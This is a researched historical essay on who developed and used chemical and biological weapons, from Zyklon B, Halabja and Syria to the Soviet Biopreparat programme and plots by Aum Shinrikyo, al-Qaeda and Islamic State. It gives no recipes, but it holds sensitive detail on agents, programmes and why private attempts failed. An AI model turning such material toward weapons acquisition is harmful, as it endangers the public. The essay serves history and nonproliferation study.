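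Some of the people who sold Zyklon B were still guilty. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, who owned a firm that distributed it, and his deputy Karl Weinbacher of supplying it knowing that the SS was using it to kill people. Both were hanged. Two years later an American tribunal acquitted the IG Farben directors who had sat on Degesch's supervisory board, because prosecutors had not shown that they knew about the killings. The camps used most of the Zyklon B they bought for fumigation, so sellers could more easily claim ignorance, and some may really not have known.

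### State attacks since 1945

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents repeatedly during its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, after building its programme with equipment and chemicals from foreign firms. Its attack with tabun near Basra in March 1984 was the first use of a nerve agent in war, 48 years after Schrader discovered it. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons, killing between 3,200 and 5,000 people by most estimates, enough in a single raid to class chemical weapons as catastrophic when an air force delivers them.

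In Syria's civil war, a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta in August 2013 killed an estimated 1,400 people (Flatoff 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). President Bashar al-Assad's government blamed the rebels. It then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes and handed over what it said was its whole stockpile. Later attacks killed civilians with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and with chlorine at Douma in 2018.

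The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention, has a team that identifies those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and it has blamed the Syrian air force for several. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* notes that an earlier joint inquiry with the United Nations blamed a non-state armed group, Islamic State (ISIS), for using mustard gas.

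The team's fifth report (OPCW, 2026) found "reasonable grounds" to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 named people and affecting dozens more. A century after Ypres, a government was still using chlorine in pressurised cylinders, but now dropped them from the air. The investigators had 53 witness statements and, for the first time, full access to the country, because Assad had fled in December 2024. The new government has an obvious interest in blaming him, but the OPCW had held the remains of the cylinder since 2017, years before that government took power. The "reasonable grounds" standard is lower than a criminal court's, and the team cannot rule that a country has broken the treaty.

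Inspectors have since found that Assad's government hid part of its chemical weapons programme. It had declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In October 2025 the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* described evidence of a nerve agent at an undeclared site. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, and Flatoff reports that some were of the type used at Ghouta. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, five years after suspending them, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). In August its inspectors confirmed that Syria had destroyed 42 of the bombs, which The Times of Israel's *Syria has started destroying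 Assad-era chemical weapon materials, UN envoy says* describes as the first such destruction since 2014.

The evidence on two current wars is less settled. OPCW laboratories have several times found CS in samples from Ukraine. Police may use this tear gas, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. After the third such finding, in June 2025, the OPCW blamed neither side, according to The Sun's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*. Ukraine's own investigation, which the OPCW assisted, found that a Russian drone dropped a CS grenade on Ukrainian troops in September 2024, according to Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*. Russia has denied using chemical weapons. CS seldom kills, so it is not a weapon of mass destruction in the sense used here, although Western intelligence agencies believe that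 Russian forces use it to drive soldiers into the open and shoot them.

The United States has concluded that Sudan's army used chemical weapons in 2024, which the army denies (The National, *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences*, 2026). The OPCW has made no such finding, and its director-general complained in November 2026 that Sudan had not supplied enough detail (The Leader, *No Seat in The Hague*, 2026). Several of the allegations involve chlorine, and one press investigation pointed to shipments meant for civilian use.

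### The four stages, agent by agent

Whether governments or companies "created" chemical weapons depends on which stage in the table counts as creation. Private and university chemists discovered most of the agents listed, but government scientists found VX, starting from ICI's amiton, and chemists at a Soviet state institute found the Novichok agents. Governments weaponised and used every agent in the table. The only private users listed are Islamic State and the sect Aum Shinrikyo, and neither discovered the agents it used. Production is the hardest stage to attribute to one side, since a state often owned the plant that a company operated.

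| Agent | Discoverer | Weaponiser | Main producers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | Carl Wilhelm Scheele, a Swedish pharmacist, 1774 | Haber and the German army, 1915 | Private firms, and new plants built for the war | Germany, Britain and others in the First World War; Syria |
| Mustard gas | University chemists, nineteenth century | Bayer, Haber's institute and the German army, 1917 | BASF and Bayer; US Army; Iraq | Both sides in the First World War; Iraq; Islamic State |
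| Tabun | Schrader at IG Farben, 1936 | German army | IG Farben subsidiary in a state-funded plant; Iraq | Iraq |
| Sarin | Schrader's team at IG Farben, 1938 | German army, then other states | State programmes, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq and Syria | Iraq; Syria; Aum Shinrikyo |
| VX | Government scientists, building on ICI's amiton | US Army | FMC in an army-owned plant | North Korea, according to the United States; Aum Shinrikyo |
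| Novichok | Soviet state institute, from the 1970s | Soviet state | Soviet state | Russia, according to Britain |
| Zyklon B | Degesch chemists, early 1920s | SS, 1941, with almost no change to the product | Private firms | SS |

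## Who developed biological weapons?

Governments ran every large biological weapons programme, and companies played a much smaller part than they did in chemical weapons. A biological weapon spreads germs, or toxins that living things produce, to cause illness. The germs occur naturally, and most of the people who identified them were doctors and university scientists trying to prevent disease. Robert Koch, for example, was a district doctor when he showed in 1876 that a bacterium causes anthrax. Unlike chlorine, anthrax had no commercial use that would have led a firm to produce it by the tonne, so governments that wanted germ weapons had to build most of the laboratories and factories themselves.

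### How many states had programmes?

A commonly cited figure is that fifteen states had biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century. Carus (2017), in *A century of biological-weapons programs (1915–2015)*, counts 23, including states that only "probably" or "possibly" had one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, list eleven, taken from two historical reviews. The reviews describe seven programmes up to 1945 and nine afterwards, but five states appear in both.

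The counts differ mainly because governments hide these programmes, so each author has to decide how much evidence is enough. The US government believes that China had a programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, but China has never acknowledged one and is not among the eleven. Some lists also include countries that never had a programme. Carus found eighteen of these when he checked the sources behind other experts' lists.

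Authors also disagree about what a programme is. The US State Department's *2025 arms control treaty compliance report* (2025) counts any effort that a country's leaders have approved to acquire or develop biological agents for possible use as weapons. By that standard, a few scientists in one laboratory could count as one programme, the same as the entire Soviet effort. Carus found that most programmes were small and unsophisticated and that many were short-lived, so the number of states with programmes is a poor measure of how dangerous those programmes were. He also found that the number of programmes active at one time rose from zero in 1920 to possibly eight in 1990, fifteen years after the international ban came into force.

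### Germany and Japan

Germany started the first modern biological weapons programme in 1915 and used it only against animals. Armies depended on horses and mules, and the Allies were buying large numbers of them abroad. The German General Staff sent agents to neutral countries, including the United States, Argentina and Romania, to infect these animals with anthrax and glanders, a disease of horses. Anton Dilger, an American-born doctor, grew the germs in a house near Washington. German commanders reportedly rejected proposals to infect people. Nobody knows how many animals the agents killed, but the sabotage had no visible effect on the war. The programme ended with Germany's defeat.

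In 1925 the Geneva Protocol banned the use of biological weapons in war but not their development. Shiro Ishii, a Japanese army doctor, reportedly concluded that any weapon worth banning must be effective. He persuaded the army to support him and in the 1930s began work in Manchuria, the part of north-east China that Japan had occupied. His organisation became known as Unit 731. Its official task was to prevent epidemics and purify water. Its main site, near Harbin, had about 3,000 staff. They deliberately infected prisoners, most of them Chinese, and cut some of them open alive. By the usual estimate, they killed at least 3,000 people in these experiments.

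Japan is the only state known to have used biological weapons against people on a large scale. From 1940 its aircraft dropped fleas carrying plague on Chinese towns, including Ningbo and Changde, and in 1942 its troops contaminated wells and food as they withdrew from parts of Zhejiang province. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that a series of attacks on towns caused an average of 330 casualties, and that one attack led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. If that estimate is right, Japan had a catastrophic weapon in the sense used here. Some historians put the total for all the attacks at 200,000 deaths or more, but deaths from the attacks are hard to distinguish from deaths in epidemics that the war would have caused anyway.

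The 1942 campaign also harmed the Japanese army. A captured soldier later told American interrogators that more than 1,700 Japanese troops had died after entering contaminated areas.

When the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria in August 1945, Unit 731 killed its remaining prisoners and blew up its buildings. The United States protected Ishii and his colleagues from prosecution in exchange for their data. A Soviet court convicted twelve other members of the Japanese programme in 1949.

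### Britain, Canada and the United States

Britain, Canada and the United States began serious work on biological weapons around the start of the Second World War, largely because they feared that Germany was doing the same. (Millett and Snyder-Beattie's list dates the British and Canadian programmes from 1925, which seems too early for anything more than discussion.) Their fear was as mistaken as the fear of a German atomic bomb that started the Manhattan Project. Germany did little work on offensive biological weapons, and Hitler prohibited it in 1942.

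British scientists tested anthrax bombs on sheep on Gruinard, a small Scottish island, and the government did not declare the island safe until 1990. The only biological weapon Britain produced in quantity was about five million pieces of cattle feed containing anthrax, which aircraft would have dropped over German farmland to kill livestock. A private company supplied the feed, and government staff added the anthrax. Britain never used the weapon and destroyed its stock after the Second World War. It gave up work on offensive biological weapons in the late 1950s.

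Frederick Banting, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering insulin, initiated Canada's programme. He lobbied a reluctant government for several years, and some of his first funding came from wealthy businessmen who had donated to a fund for war research. None of these programmes came closer to a private beginning, but Banting still wanted the state to take over the work, as Szilard had with the atomic bomb, and it did. Canada later produced anthrax for its allies and provided a large testing ground in Alberta. Its offensive programme ended in 1969, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie.

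The American programme started in 1942 under George Merck, the president of the drug company Merck & Co., but he was working for the government, and the army soon took over most of the work. The programme had nearly 4,000 staff by the end of the war. The army built a factory in Indiana to fill anthrax bombs, but the war ended before production began. Pfizer, another drug company, had no use for anthrax bombs, but it could use a factory for growing germs, so it leased the plant to make antibiotics.

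During the Cold War, the United States stockpiled germs and toxins to use against people, as well as crop diseases. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *the germy paradox* notes that the targets of Cold War programmes included cities and agriculture. China and North Korea accused the United States of spreading disease during the Korean War, but Soviet documents published in 1998 indicate that the evidence was faked. Carus (2015) warns in *The History of Biological Weapons Use* that some supposed attacks never happened and that others have little evidence behind them. This is one reason to be careful with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's count of 18 cases of "use (or possible use)" by states between 1915 and 2000.

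President Nixon ended the offensive programme in November 1969, and the army had destroyed its stocks by 1973. His advisers argued that the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and that a cheap weapon able to kill many people would mostly help weaker states. Nixon's decision made the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 much easier to negotiate.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the Convention in April 1972 and then expanded its programme. The army had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, but by the early 1970s Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded the government that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. In 1973 a secret decree led to the creation of Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to develop vaccines and medicines for civilians.

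Biopreparat made real medicines, which helped hide its main purpose. Its institutes came under the civilian agency for the microbiological industry, but an army general ran Biopreparat, and the military decided which weapons it wanted and paid for much of the work. Many junior employees did not know what their research was for. Unlike DuPont, the private contractor at Hanford, Biopreparat was part of the government, though its name and products made it look like an ordinary private drug manufacturer.

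Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy head when the Soviet Union collapsed, estimated that it had employed more than 30,000 people at its peak in the 1980s. He put the total at about 60,000 when he included the military laboratories and the institutes working on crop and livestock diseases. No other biological programme was nearly as large. Western intelligence agencies did not realise the size of the Soviet programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989.

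Biopreparat's scientists tried to make germs more effective as weapons than those found in nature. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, the Soviet programme developed germs that were more virulent, survived better outside the body, resisted treatment or were harder to diagnose. It is uncertain how many of these reached the arsenal, and much of what outsiders know comes from Alibek, who sometimes described work he had not seen. Koblentz (2004) says in *Pathogens as Weapons* that experts believe genetic engineering for advanced biological weapons had not gone beyond research.

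The programme also included smallpox, a contagious disease that killed about 30% of unvaccinated people who caught it. In 1958 the Soviet Union had proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, and donated much of the vaccine. The World Health Organization announced in 1980 that the campaign had succeeded, and countries stopped vaccinating. That made smallpox a more powerful weapon, because each year more people had no immunity. The Soviet army kept a stock of it at Zagorsk, near Moscow, and in the 1980s Biopreparat worked on better ways to produce it at Vector, an institute in Siberia. Alibek said the army kept tonnes of smallpox and planned to deliver it to American cities by long-range missile. Historians have not confirmed that any missile was armed with smallpox.

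Soviet leaders seem to have broken the treaty partly because they did not believe that the United States was obeying it. Alibek wrote that he had been sure the United States had a programme until he visited several former weapons sites there in December 1991 and found them abandoned or converted to other uses. Koblentz argues that secrecy tends to make states misjudge what their opponents are doing with biological weapons, and that it also weakens civilian control of the programmes.

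#### The leak at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. The wind carried them over the southern edge of the city. People began to fall ill within days, and at least 66 died.

Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. The secret police confiscated hospital records, and local authorities warned people about buying meat from private sellers. When the United States accused the Soviet Union in 1980 of hiding an accident with a biological weapon, the Soviet government repeated its claim about the meat. Soviet doctors visiting the United States in 1988 still gave that explanation, and several American scientists found it plausible.

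One of those scientists was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, who led an investigation in Sverdlovsk after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the police, and these showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. Meselson's team worked out where the victims had been on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip of the city that began at the laboratory and ran downwind, and livestock had died further along the same line, which contaminated meat could not explain. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, had already admitted in May 1992 that the military was responsible.

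#### How the programme ended

Yeltsin confirmed in April 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and ordered an end to it. Biopreparat's institutes lost most of their funding and many of their scientists, and Western governments later worried that other states or terrorists might recruit some of those scientists. American and British inspectors visited several Biopreparat sites under an agreement with Russia. Russia never let them into the main military laboratories, including the one at Zagorsk, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. Nobody outside Russia can therefore be confident that the whole programme ended.

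### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq began work on biological weapons in 1974, made little progress, and started again in the mid-1980s during its war with Iran. It wanted a weapon that could deter or hurt stronger enemies. Koblentz reports that in 1991 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the program's cost at $100 million to $200 million. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with anthrax bacteria and toxins. It never used them, probably because it feared American or Israeli retaliation.

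Iraq said it destroyed these weapons in 1991, after its defeat. It told United Nations inspectors that it had never had an offensive programme, and described its main production plant, Al Hakam, as a factory for animal feed. The inspectors noticed that Iraq had imported far more nutrients for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. In 1995 Iraq admitted to the programme, and the inspectors demolished the plant the following year. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States claimed that the country had restarted its programme, but US investigators later found no biological weapons.

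South Africa's programme, Project Coast, ran from 1981 until the end of white minority rule in the mid-1990s. Wouter Basson, an army doctor, directed it through front companies the military had set up. The biological side was small and mostly produced poisons and infected items for murdering opponents of apartheid, such as chocolates containing anthrax or toxins. Witnesses told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1998 that scientists had also looked for a way to make black people infertile without their knowledge. South Africa never had a biological weapon its army could use in battle. A court acquitted Basson of all criminal charges in 2002.

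### Why contagion matters

Most programmes concentrated on diseases that rarely or never spread from one person to another, such as anthrax. Commanders want a weapon that affects only the enemy, and an epidemic may cross the front line or return to the country that started it. Koblentz's list of the main drawbacks of biological weapons includes their delayed effects, their dependence on the weather and the risk of infecting friendly forces, which the Japanese deaths in 1942 demonstrated.

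Soviet planners had less reason to worry about smallpox spreading back to their own population if they intended to use it against a distant enemy in a war that would already involve nuclear weapons. They could also vaccinate Soviet soldiers and civilians. Japan had used plague, which can also be contagious, but only locally, and it never had missiles that could reach another continent.

The number of anthrax deaths depends on how many people are exposed to the spores. The Sverdlovsk leak killed dozens of people, but the victims did not infect anyone else. Smallpox spreads from person to person, so it can kill people who were nowhere near the original attack. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that natural smallpox killed perhaps ten times as many people in the twentieth century as the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed more than 50 million. A smallpox attack on several cities after vaccination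 had stopped might have caused a global catastrophe. It would almost certainly not have killed everyone, since a vaccine existed and health workers had already eradicated the disease once.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie say there is no evidence that any state programme directly tried to develop or use a weapon that could threaten humanity's survival. They add that this could change if a government wanted such a weapon as a deterrent, particularly if the Convention broke down. Their finding is reassuring about governments' intentions, though the closed Russian laboratories leave some doubt. But Soviet planners could have caused a worldwide epidemic without intending to, because they could not have confined smallpox to American cities once it had spread there.

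### Current allegations

The State Department's compliance report, published in April 2025 and covering 2024, makes its strongest accusations against Russia and North Korea. It says that both have offensive biological weapons programmes and are violating the Convention. Its findings on Iran and China are weaker:

| State | American finding |
|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme, which it inherited from the Soviet Union and has continued to develop |
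| North Korea | Has a national offensive programme, and has had some biological weapons capability since at least the 1960s |
| Iran | Has not given up its intention to research biological agents and toxins for offensive purposes |
| China | Has done military research on toxins that raises concerns, and may not have eliminated its past programme |

All four governments deny having biological weapons. Russia states in its annual declarations to other members of the Convention that it has "nothing new to declare" about its defensive research. China has never mentioned an offensive programme in its declarations, and Iran has described its work as defensive studies.

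American findings have changed over the years. A report covering 2002 and 2003 also named Cuba and Syria, according to the Arms Control Association. In 2019 the United States said only that it could not conclude that Russia had met its duty to eliminate the Soviet programme, as quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. By 2021 it said that Russia "maintains an offensive" programme, according to a measure before the US Congress.

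The public version of the 2025 report gives little of the evidence behind these judgements. For Russia, it cites expensive renovations at the former Zagorsk laboratory and Russia's refusal to open its military sites. Both are suspicious, given the history, but a government might also renovate a laboratory for defensive research. American intelligence has made serious mistakes before, underestimating the Soviet programme and believing in an Iraqi one that no longer existed.

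In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, in turn accused the United States and its allies of breaking the Convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) points out that he offered no documented evidence. In June, Russia's defence ministry said that newly declassified American documents supported its claims about US-funded laboratories in Ukraine, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The ministry cited a map of laboratories that had studied the germs behind plague, anthrax and other diseases. Public health laboratories study the same germs to diagnose and treat people, so the map does not show that anyone was making weapons.

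No international body can settle these disputes through investigations like the OPCW's into chemical attacks in Syria. The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members but no binding system of inspection, and it relies on declarations that many governments submit late, incompletely or not at all. Its members spent 2025 trying to agree on ways to strengthen it, but procedural deadlock prevented them from adopting a final report, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict.

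## What happened when private groups tried?

Private groups have used or plotted to use chemical, biological or radiological materials several hundred times since 1990. None of their attacks has killed thousands of people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that made the most serious attempt, had plenty of money and its own scientists, yet its two main sarin attacks killed about 20 people.

### Counting the attempts

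The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database contains more than 200,000 attacks from 1970 to 2019. It lists 38 of them, fewer than one in 5,000, as biological.

That database leaves out plots that ended before an attack. START, a research consortium at the same university, built another database, POICN, to include them. The name stands for Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and Non-state Actors. *Pick Your POICN*, the article that introduced it, describes 517 events between 1990 and 2017, all involving people with an ideological motive.

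POICN includes some very early signs of interest. *From Factors to Actors* (Breiger, Pinson and Ackerman, 2016) explains that the lowest category is a "proto-plot", such as the discovery of a chemical weapons manual with no evidence of an actual plan. The higher categories are plots, attempts to acquire a material, and actual or attempted use. The researchers also grade how credible each event is. Just over half the events receive the top grade, which requires three independent sources, or two with opposing biases.

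Most of the events in POICN involved chemical agents. NDU Press (2018), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, reports 400 chemical events, 107 biological and 55 radiological, which add up to more than 517 because some events involved several kinds of agent. *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) classifies 35 of the 88 US events from 1990 to 2013 as plots or failed attempts to acquire a material, six as ending with possession, and 47 as attacks.

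More than half of the American cases ended in an attack, but the attackers often used things that anyone could buy. The same is true elsewhere. One of the chemical attacks in POICN, for example, was a horrible crime but did not involve a weapon of mass destruction. Near Kandahar, Afghanistan, in 2008, two men on motorcycles sprayed schoolgirls with acid from water pistols, blinding two of them.

START has since extended the database to 2024. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. Only 28 of the 284 were biological, and since 2011 every biological attack has used a toxin rather than a living germ. About 3% of all events involved attempts to get nuclear material. Over 35 years, the attacks killed at least 546 people and injured at least 5,845. The real figures are probably higher, because public reports on some attacks don't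 give casualties. But by the lower of the usual estimates, the Iraqi air force's 1988 raid on Halabja killed almost six times as many people as the recorded deaths from all these attacks.

These totals exclude ordinary criminals, who are private actors too. START's separate database of criminal cases has only 71 events so far, mostly from 2014 to 2023, but they caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Between 2015 and 2017, one criminal group released chloropicrin in Hawaiian nightclubs. Chloropicrin is a pesticide that armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. The group got it through its own termite fumigation company and by burgling competitors. Binder found that criminals could be as sophisticated as terrorists, and that neither usually had much skill in chemistry or biology.

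### Who tries, and why most plots fail

McCann (2024), in *Outbreak*, studied what distinguishes terrorists who pursue biological weapons from those who don't. He combined POICN with records of attacks using other weapons, then used regressions to estimate how strongly each characteristic predicts pursuit, holding the others constant. The best predictors were the type of actor (an individual or a group, for example) and its ideology. Pursuit was less common in ethnically diverse countries and in better-governed ones, though the strength of the relationship with governance varied with the measure he used.

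Breiger and colleagues studied 175 well-documented POICN events of all kinds and found that religious extremists were less likely than other perpetrators to have actually obtained a material. A cluster of cases in South Asia, including the Kandahar attack, showed the opposite pattern, however, possibly because the authorities there were not watching extremists closely.

Many plots fail because the police find out about them. START's *UWT Program Lead Presents on Terrorist CBRN Plot Interdiction*, a summary of a talk by Binder, reports 308 failed or abandoned plots between 1990 and 2024. A high proportion were discovered through chance encounters with police, and relatively few through informants or undercover agents, although the public record probably understates the role of electronic surveillance. If luck exposes so many plots, the police have probably missed others, though they are very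 unlikely to have missed one that killed thousands of people.

Some of the plotters were never close to having a weapon. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) describes Demetrius Van Crocker, a Tennessee man who tried in 2004 to get sarin and explosives from an undercover FBI agent. Others switched to a simpler weapon. Binder counts 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, at least 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons. In Sydney in 2017, a cell working for the Islamic State abandoned a planned chemical attack, failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and then returned to the chemical plan before the police stopped it.

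### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara started Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga school in 1984. In 1989 it gained legal recognition as a religious corporation, which brought tax privileges and made the police reluctant to interfere. It had about 10,000 followers in Japan and claimed many more in Russia. Members handed over their savings and property, and it ran businesses, including computer shops. Estimates of its assets range from several hundred million dollars to more than a billion.

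Asahara preached that the world was heading for Armageddon. He hoped to start a war between the United States and Japan and bring down the Japanese government, according to *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018). His followers included graduates of leading universities. Hideo Murai, who had studied astrophysics, directed the scientific work. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in organic chemistry, made the nerve agents, and Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology and veterinary medicine, led the biological work.

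Aum began with biological weapons, in 1990, and failed completely. It tried several times to spread botulinum toxin, a poison that bacteria produce, and in 1993 it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo. Neighbours complained of a bad smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, says Aum failed because it never had a form of anthrax that could cause disease, had no bacteria that could produce botulinum toxin, and lacked competent staff. Even so, many publications, including professional journals, have reported that the sect produced the toxin.

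Aum was also interested in nuclear weapons, but it got no further than enquiries. In 1993 it bought a sheep station in Western Australia, partly to look for uranium. Kiyohide Hayakawa, a senior member who often travelled to Russia, wrote a note to himself asking what a nuclear warhead would cost. He bought a large Russian helicopter, but there is no evidence that Aum obtained fissile material.

Aum's chemists did better. Tsuchiya made sarin in 1993, and the sect began building a plant meant to produce about 70 tonnes of it. The plant leaked and never worked properly, so the sect had to rely on much smaller amounts from its laboratories. It also made a little VX and used it to murder a man in December 1994.

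On 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin at night in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. They were targeting three judges who seemed likely to rule against the group in a land dispute. The judges survived, but the gas killed seven other people and injured about 600. An eighth victim died in 2008. The police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured, and Aum remained free to operate for another nine months.

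On 1 January 1995, a national newspaper reported that police had found chemical traces of sarin near Aum's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji. The sect destroyed most of its stock to hide the evidence. In March, expecting a police raid, it hurriedly made a new, impure batch. On 20 March five members released this sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, all bound for the district with the main government offices. The usual count is 13 deaths, and a fourteenth victim died in 2020. About 5,500 people went to hospital, but most had mild symptoms or were simply frightened. The police raided Aum two days after the attack.

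#### Why so much money bought so little

Aum's sarin in Tokyo was of poor quality, and the sect had no effective way of spreading it. Haste explains much of these failures, but not all, because Aum had been working on weapons for five years by then. A better-prepared attack in such a crowded place could have killed far more people.

The way Asahara ran the sect was a more lasting problem. He valued loyalty above competence, and few people could tell him or his favourites that something wasn't working. Endo told two senior colleagues, a metallurgist and a doctor, that he had mastered a laboratory technique in two weeks. A trained researcher at a Japanese laboratory had tried it for six months without success. Neither colleague had any responsibility for the biological work, and Leitenberg doubts that they could have helped. Nobody checked Endo's work the way DuPont's engineers had checked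 the physicists' plans for Hanford.

Secrecy made such help harder to get, because Aum could not advertise for experienced weapons scientists or ask outsiders for advice. Its members had to acquire tacit knowledge through their own mistakes, some of which poisoned them. Aum also spread its efforts thinly. While its biologists and chemists struggled, other members tried to mass-produce automatic rifles and completed hardly any.

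Aum made two nerve agents without any known help from a government, and it carried on after killing seven people with one of them. Its record therefore doesn't prove that private groups can't make these weapons, though it is often cited as proof. But Aum had several years, a great deal of money and unusually tolerant police, and it still made far less nerve agent than Germany, which produced thousands of tons of tabun during the Second World War.

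### The Rajneeshees

A sect with more modest aims made many more people ill with germs than Aum did. The Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, had a commune in Oregon. In September 1984 a few of them contaminated food at ten restaurants in a nearby town with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. At least 751 people fell ill, but nobody died. This was a trial run for a larger attack, which the group's leaders never carried out. They had hoped to win a county election in November by making other residents too ill to vote.

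The Rajneeshees succeeded because they needed only a common germ and a way to get it into food, and it didn't matter to them whether anyone died. Health officials first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. The truth came out a year later, after Rajneesh fell out with his closest aides and publicly accused them. Databases may therefore be missing other small attacks that looked like natural outbreaks.

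Groups that wanted to kill on a huge scale have usually had little ability to do so. In 1972 Chicago authorities charged two students who led a group called RISE. The students had hoped to kill most of humanity with disease and repopulate the world with people who shared their environmental beliefs. No state programme is known to have had such an aim.

### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda tried to develop anthrax in Afghanistan before the American invasion in the autumn of 2001. Leitenberg describes this as a "mildly serious effort" that achieved nothing. Al-Qaeda assigned the work to a Malaysian who had a bachelor's degree from an American college and had tested blood and urine samples in the army. It also paid a Pakistani microbiologist to buy equipment in Europe and find a dangerous strain of anthrax, but he failed. Two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists also offered their services, but as far as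 anyone knows, their advice did not help the biological work.

Al-Qaeda's chemical experiments in Afghanistan consisted of killing caged animals with cyanide. Hundreds of articles and official studies showed or described the experiments, although Leitenberg does not think they amounted to chemical weapons.

Insurgents in Iraq had more money, and the war made it easier to hide. From late 2003 the Al-Abud network, which included former members of Saddam Hussein's security services, recruited two chemists to make tabun and mustard gas. Neither was competent, and American investigators broke up the network by June 2004. Leitenberg disputes the investigators' official report, which referred to the "maturity" of the network's chemical weapons production, and calls that description false. Other insurgents, including al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, later added chlorine to truck bombs. The chlorine contributed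 little to the harm, and the attacks stopped in 2007.

### The Islamic State

The Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, was a private actor with some of the advantages of a state. From 2014 to 2017 it held Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, where it collected taxes and controlled the university. Its chemists could work without worrying about the police, and it had the money to buy what they needed.

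Islamic State began using chlorine and other industrial chemicals in 2014. In 2015 it made mustard gas, and Leitenberg says it was the first private group to make a chemical warfare agent since Aum. He thinks one French citizen was probably responsible. The US military attributes more of the work to an Iraqi known as Abu Malik, whom an American air strike killed in January 2015. It says he had worked at one of Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons plants. Leitenberg is sceptical, because the inspectors who had investigated Saddam's programme had never heard of him.

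The results were poor either way. The mustard gas was of low quality and the Islamic State never had much of it. The group fired it in shells and rockets that were not designed for chemicals. Jane's, a defence information company, had counted 76 reported chemical attacks by October 2017:

| Agent reported | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Chlorine | 28 |
| Mustard gas | 17 |
| Not specified | 31 |

Leitenberg warns that these numbers may be much too high. They came from the Syrian government and the Islamic State, both of which had reasons to exaggerate, and international investigators verified only a handful of the mustard attacks. He found few reported injuries and no deaths. Those counts seem slightly too low, since Iraqi officials said an attack on the town of Taza in March 2016 killed a small child and injured hundreds.

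Holding territory helped the Islamic State make a type of chemical weapon used in the First World War, but it didn't give the group a state's skills. The group promised to defend Mosul with chemical weapons but never managed to do so on any significant scale. It also overlooked two powerful radioactive sources from a hospital, which were stored on the university campus the whole time it held the city.

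Even so, Binder thinks researchers have neglected insurgents by treating them as terrorists. At least 43% of the attacks in START's database took place in or near an active insurgency. Insurgents often have more resources than terrorists and a safer place to work, and their use of chemical weapons has become more sophisticated over the past 40 years. But Binder found little sign that insurgents had seriously pursued biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

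### Are private groups more willing than states?

Frerichs, Salerno and colleagues at Sandia, a US government laboratory, compared states with private groups and individuals in *Historical Precedence and Technical Requirements of Biological Weapons Use* (2004). They concluded that private groups and individuals had generally been more willing than states to use germs and toxins, and that they concentrated on whatever was easy to get.

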